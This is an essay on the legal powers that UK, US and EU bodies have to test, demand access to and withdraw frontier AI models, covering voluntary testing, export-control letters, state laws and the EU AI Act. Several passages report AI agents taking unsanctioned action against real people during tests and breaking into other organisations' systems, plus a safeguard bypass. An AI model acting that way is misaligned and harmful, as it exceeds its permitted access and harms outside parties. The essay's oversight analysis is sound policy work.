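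The White House had reportedly asked the companies only to wait, but for testing before release, a delay can be as bad as a refusal. On 22 September, three days before ITPro reported the request, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If American officials finish their review just before a launch, AISI can still test the public version afterwards, but customers will already have the model by the time the developer can fix any problems AISI finds.

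The government announced on 12 October that AISI had access to the latest models. In a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said ministers had been working with the US government and the companies to "retain" early access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. The *Telegraph*, which first reported the change in US policy, credited Narayan's own lobbying.

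The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported American request, so AISI's access to its model did not prove that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed giving access to theirs. There is better evidence for OpenAI, which said in December that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, which shows that they were still cooperating on an older model, but Narayan did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

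When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports. He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Both points seem right. British ministers had won the access back by persuasion, and nothing they announced would stop the White House from making the same request again.

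### Is consent good enough?

Voluntary testing has achieved a good deal. AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to the science department's annual report, cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI worked with it and with CAISI to fix weaknesses the testers had found. Over several generations of models, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours.

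AISI cannot take all the credit for that improvement, because developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards and employ their own testers. The published figures also don't show how many of AISI's suggestions the companies rejected. That number would matter most to a critic of voluntary testing, because a developer could fix the cheap problems, ignore an expensive one, and still look cooperative.

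The government has also benefited. On 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which used AISI's test of the model to warn that AI could now do hacking work that once required rare expertise. AISI could not have supplied that evidence so early if Anthropic had withheld the model.

Supporters of the present arrangement also argue that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them, that voluntary tests start sooner than compulsory ones, and that trust grows with each test.

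The claim about sharing has some support. Developers have shown AISI unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal monitoring systems, and a company's lawyers might well withhold all three from a body that could fine it. Companies also benefit from cooperating because state institutes hold national security information that developers lack, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, which also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Companies would still have that reason to cooperate if AISI gained legal powers, although they might want more legal protection before talking freely.

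Comparison with the rest of Europe adds only weak evidence that Anthropic preferred a tester without powers. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about their access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* relays that only the German agency confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. These agencies are not regulators of AI models, however, and AISI had already spent more than two years building a specialist team and a relationship with the company. Those advantages alone could explain the difference.

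If anything, the events of 2024 suggest the opposite. AISI had no power to punish anyone that spring, yet some developers withheld their models. Access improved over the following months, while Labour promised a law and Kyle talked of making the testing agreements binding. Probably the companies had come to trust AISI and also wanted to show that no law was needed, but we can't tell from the timing alone how much each mattered.

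Testing by consent can be very fast when the company is willing. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, and a formal demand with a right of appeal could easily have taken longer. Consent loses this speed advantage when the company is unwilling. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, which would have been enough time for both of AISI's quicker levels of testing. A legal power would not have to slow down testing with willing companies if AISI used it only after a refusal.

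The claim about trust fits most of AISI's history. The institute ran its first few pre-release tests in early 2024 and had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, and its partners gave it deeper access to their systems over that time. A tester's mistakes can also damage trust. During the test on 28 July 2026, AISI's AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people in 10 of 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1, AISI probably could not have run its most dangerous tests for much of September.

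Nobody has produced evidence that this accident led Anthropic to withhold the model, and Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) continued to work together to explain the accident. If the reports about the White House are right, their relationship may have been sound all along. AISI had signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but that agreement would not have protected it from the White House.

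## The United States: a testing centre without powers, and the authorities that have them

CAISI, the American partner in that agreement, has no more power over developers than AISI has. But other American authorities can demand documents, fine companies and take a model off the market with a single letter, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### A testing centre inside a standards agency

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Department of Commerce responsible for weights, measures and technical standards. NIST writes guidelines rather than regulations, and companies can ignore them unless a contract or another agency's rule makes them binding. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) describes the agency's work on AI as research, testing, guidelines, standards and help with applying good practice.

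Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". He announced its new mandate in a public statement, much as Kyle had announced AISI's in Munich four months earlier. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, and to reach voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to check foreign models for hidden back doors. He also told it to resist foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies.

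The second change of name followed an order of 29 September 2026. Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence and "non-statutory documents", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI could change its name so easily because Congress had not written it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would not by itself give CAISI any power over developers.

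CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with their developers. The first two, which NIST signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not require anyone to publish the results.

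The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. It dismissed a director within days of hiring them in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Around the time of the first appointment, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, CNA reports.

In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a system for testing models before release, but he did not give CAISI stronger powers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their ability to hack. The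 order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the qualifying models too narrowly or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not easily judge how officials had dealt with these problems.

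Congress had not made AI reviews compulsory by early December. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was still calling for compulsory reviews on 17 November because the existing ones were voluntary. His bill would give the NSA the power to test. So CAISI began and ended the year with no legal right to demand a model or a document from anyone.

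### The reporting rule of 2023

The federal government has made one attempt to compel AI developers in general to disclose their safety tests. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from companies if they are needed to administer the act. The Department of Commerce has long used it to survey whether industries could supply the armed forces.

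Biden told the department to use the same power on AI developers. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, more than any model was then publicly known to have used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of its own safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

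Biden's order gave officials only the power to require information. They could read a developer's test results, but the order gave them no right to run their own tests or delay a release. NIST's task was to write guidance on how to test. The reports went to another part of the same department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to demand the reports. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The scheme had lasted less than 15 months, and no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

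A challenger would have had a reasonable case. Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, and requiring regular reports on the dangers of a commercial product is very different from surveying what factories can make. The government could answer that the armed forces were going to depend on AI, so it needed to know whether the technology was reliable and safe from theft. That argument is fairly good for a model the Pentagon might buy, but weaker for a general system of safety oversight. Relying on it also became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

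The maximum fine was also small. Wilfully refusing to answer under section 705 is a crime, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can easily afford the $10,000. An executive could also face up to a year in prison, and that threat would have mattered more.

Biden imposed the duty without a vote in Congress, which allowed his successor to remove it the same way before anyone could test the scheme's legal weakness. A later president could also revive the duty without a vote, provided that Congress keeps renewing the act.

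### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary testing order, Lutnick imposed a binding requirement on Anthropic. He wrote that the company now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

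Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to an American company's complaint to senior officials. The company said researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company in confidence that a particular kind of export now needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia.

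This is a power to prohibit, exercised through licensing. A person who wilfully breaks American export control law can face up to 20 years in prison. Trump's promise in section 3(c) did not prevent the use of this power, since it limited only that part of his order, and another clause preserved the powers departments already had.

It is doubtful that those powers covered the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export control law unprecedented. The main difficulty is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress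 was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply the government could make. Access may eventually transfer part of the technology, because a foreign rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, although Commerce could point out that Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

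The second ground also fits badly, because it concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada asked a federal court in Washington to strike the letter down. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

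On 26 June he had exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he had lifted the remaining controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

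A minister with doubtful legal grounds obtained a worldwide withdrawal and then a set of promises in under three weeks. Anthropic complied before any court had reviewed the letter. Few companies would risk criminal charges to find out whether an order was valid, so the power is effective even if its legal basis is weak.

However, export controls are a crude tool for safety because they restrict who receives a technology. A letter like this one does not stop an American from misusing a model, except by accident when the company cannot tell American users from foreign ones. The law also did not require anyone to test the models first. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not mention CAISI, although both bodies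 report to him.

The letter probably also made the government's requests harder to refuse. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. The same administration made the September request to hold models back from AISI.

### An accord without penalties, and a regulator with some

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring say the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into systems. Each company is to have an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor and board oversight.

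The accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". It gives the government no right to see an audit or to act on a bad one. A company that ignored its auditor would break no law, though it would break a promise to the president, which may hurt the company under this president.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and written answers from companies, and can ask a court to order them to comply if they refuse. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

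The FTC is most useful against a company that misleads its customers. If the invented Larkfield falsely told its American customers that an outside auditor had approved its model, the FTC could act. It would have a harder case if Larkfield released a dangerous model without making any promises, because it would have to show that the release was unfair. This means showing that the release caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order.

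### What the states require

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

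California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can incur that penalty by failing to follow its own published plan, which makes the plan legally binding. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan's safety measures, so companies have some reason to promise little. Developers assess their own models, and no state official has a right to test them.

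New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and left only duties to disclose.

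In both states the company assesses its own model, and the attorney general acts on what it reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit, which large developers will need every year from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* says this requirement distinguishes the Illinois bill from the other two. An auditor can find differences between what a company wrote and what it did. But in most audit systems the company pays the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient so as not to lose the client.

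California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address the problem of who oversees AI auditors. SB 813 centres on private organisations that the state recognises as competent to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 on a public register of AI auditors. Neither has a state agency test frontier models. States have mostly given themselves powers to require information and impose penalties, and have left the technical judgement to AI companies and private auditors.

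### Overriding the states, and the powers Congress might create

Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI, but Congress has not yet passed a law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband grants from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

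An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has legislated, or when an agency acts within powers Congress gave it. In July 2026, the FTC proposed to declare that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC had no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

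Pressure may lead states to weaken their AI laws even when they are not legally required to. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor had wanted to revise the act since he signed it in 2024.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the central subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan proposed to let stronger state laws survive and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had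 not agreed to her changes.

The AI industry wants a single rulebook, arguing that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of definitions and that smaller firms suffer most. This argument is fair for AI laws in general, but weaker for rules that apply only to a handful of very rich developers. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he called three years "a lifetime in AI" and objected to blocking the states for that long.

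The FRONTIER Act would also create the emergency power that Lutnick had to improvise. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes orders restricting a frontier model when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. The government might still be able to use an export letter if it gave a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign army would get the technology.

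Two other bills would give powers to bodies other than CAISI. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut off a system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It also notes a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face may fall into this gap, because it began inside an OpenAI test with a model OpenAI had not released.

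Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to a full system of testing before release. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from endless delay, but an agency short of testers would let models through by default.

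An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, gave CAISI a larger role. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed private auditors would have examined developers twice a year and reported to CAISI's director, who could have asked for extra audits. The auditors could have referred violations to the federal and state attorneys general, who, rather than CAISI, would have sought penalties in court.

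Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Any of these bills will therefore probably need Trump's signature, and he has preferred voluntary testing agreements and a federal standard that limits the states.

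## The European AI Office: testing and enforcement in one body

The European Union already has most of the powers over frontier models that these American bills would create. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand a developer's documents, test its model without its consent, order it to take the model off the market and fine it if it refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information.

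The European AI Office supervises and tests models, but it is part of the European Commission. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Legally, every reference to the office in the Act is a reference to the Commission. So AI Office staff may examine a model and recommend a fine, but the Commission takes the binding decision, and a company that objects has to sue the Commission. The AI Office is about as independent of the Commission as AISI is of the government department that houses it. It differs from AISI mainly because the EU's legislators gave the Commission legal powers over developers.

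### The duties the Commission can enforce

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a model, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

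Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The 2024 text presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can add other models based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also record and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

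These duties go further than California's because a developer has to reduce the risk, not only follow its own plan. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. If the invented company Larkfield found that its model gave someone a little help growing a pathogen, it would have to reduce that risk, but it could argue with the Commission for a long time about whether it had done enough.

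The code of practice is meant to narrow that argument. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Signing is voluntary and doesn't replace any legal duties, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way.

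The Commission has given companies reasons to sign the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under its guidelines, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and other companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed.

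Parts of the code are still open to interpretation. One of its commitments requires a company to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the controls work. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets these terms and adds a checklist.

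A company could also contest whether it must use outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has said the Act requires external experts to test very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation, but the Act's preamble allows internal or independent external testing, and the firmer expectation of outside testers comes from the code. A developer that had not signed the code would have a reasonable defence if the Commission tried to fine it for relying on its own staff.

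The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission therefore has to check a model's release date before it alleges a breach. Providers that publish a model under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### From an alert to a recall

Suppose Larkfield sells access to its model in Europe. The AI Office can look into the model on its own initiative or when others prompt it. Companies that build on the model can complain under Article 89, though the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves. Larkfield's employees can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

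The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can choose whether to use its other powers to investigate. An alert puts no duty on Larkfield, so there is no penalty at this stage.

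Article 91 lets the Commission require Larkfield to provide the documentation it must produce under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the company complies. The Commission can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, which cannot demand documents itself. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Larkfield must reply, and the Commission can fine it if it refuses or misleads the Commission, whether intentionally or through negligence.

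Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents were not enough. For models with systemic risk, the office can also run an evaluation to investigate such a risk, particularly after an alert. Before either kind of evaluation, the office must consult the AI Board, but the board has no veto. The Commission then requests access to the model and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Refusing access can also lead to a fine.

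The Commission clarified the extent of this access only in July 2026, when it adopted its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. A formal decision sets out what Larkfield must provide and by when. It can cover the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, at any level of access that Larkfield's own employees have. The Commission can also require Larkfield to switch off logging so that the company can't see the testers' questions. AISI, by contrast, had to ask developers for deep access, and in 2024 it asked them for a promise on logging. Access to the weights is useful only if the testers have the expertise to study them.

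Articles 91 and 92 do not mention a right to enter and search Larkfield's offices. If the company refused to give officials access to its model, they could fine it but would still not have the model.

Under Article 93 the Commission can order changes or prohibit a model. The article speaks of "requesting" measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, so these requests are closer to orders. They come in three kinds, with different conditions:

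- The Commission can tell Larkfield to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which makes companies from outside the EU appoint a representative there.
- It can tell Larkfield to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
- It can tell Larkfield to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate.

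The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If Larkfield had weak safeguards, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would normally have to evaluate the model before ordering better ones. Oddly, the power to withdraw a model has no such condition. I doubt this gives the Commission much more freedom, because EU law requires it to act proportionately and a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough.

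The Commission can also make an offer binding and close the matter if Larkfield, during talks with the AI Office, offers to reduce a systemic risk. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no finding against them. Such a settlement is probably the fastest way to get a real change from a company that would rather avoid a dispute.

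Companies can release a model without the Commission's permission, so a dangerous one could be on sale before officials have read anything about it. The procedural rules partly deal with this by letting the Commission order interim measures in urgent situations, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

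This emergency power may be open to challenge, though no court has ruled on it. The Commission wrote it into its own procedural rules, and the articles of the Act that authorise those rules refer to detailed arrangements for evaluations and to safeguards for companies facing fines. A company could argue that a power to block a release needed a clearer basis in the Act. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that an urgent version of that power adds little.

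### The company's rights and the size of the fine

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance gives to sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

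Fines need a longer procedure. The Commission sends Larkfield its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. Larkfield can see the documents behind the findings, except for some confidential ones that only its outside lawyers and experts may read. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

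Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the rule can be much harsher on a small developer.

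The same maximum fine applies whether the company breaches its duties, withholds documents, denies access to a model or ignores an order. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding documents or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. If the maximum were lower for refusing access, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to keep the testers out.

It is harder to say whether €600 million would deter a frontier developer. The maximum fine is based on the preceding year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If the company's turnover tripled to €60 billion the following year, the maximum would be only 1% of that year's turnover. Delaying an important model by a few months could cost such a company more than the fine. A withdrawal order would be a more serious threat, since the company could lose its European sales of that model, but the penalty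 for defying the order is also a fine.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Before August 2026 the AI Office, like AISI, depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the situation in May. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cyber model. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about Mythos without agreeing to give them access, while AISI had already tested the model. A Commission spokesman would not say whether officials had asked for access.

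The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

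According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked about security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen said the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that the companies the Commission contacted included Chinese ones. The Commission did not publish the companies' names, and receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

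Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds that the Commission titled the document "Simple request for information". The label is confusing because, as Mondaq explains, a company may leave a simple request unanswered when the AI Office investigates AI systems, meaning products that contain a model. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for not replying, so the recipients probably had to answer. Virkkunen later said that the largest companies had done so.

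In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's inquiries to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since they involved models under test.

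The Commission asked both companies more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reporting duty therefore does little to reveal incidents that companies have not noticed.

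Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93, no interim measure and no fine against a provider of a general-purpose model. On 2 December it sent Google, Apple and Meta another round of information requests, about apps that make fake nude images. It sent these under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than under its powers over general-purpose models.

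If Anthropic was right that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 in September, the AI Office did not have the model to evaluate, although a month earlier it had gained the right to demand access to models on the European market. The Commission may have had no grounds to demand this one, because a model that nobody in Europe could use was arguably not on that market.

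### Too few people, too slow, too exposed to Washington?

The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, which does not enforce rules against companies, had more than 100 technical staff that summer. The comparison is rough, because the AI Office has other units and can draw on lawyers elsewhere in the Commission. Still, it suggests that the Office, which has the right to test models, has fewer people to do so than AISI. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

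The AI Office's workload is also growing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But it gave the Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for those inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

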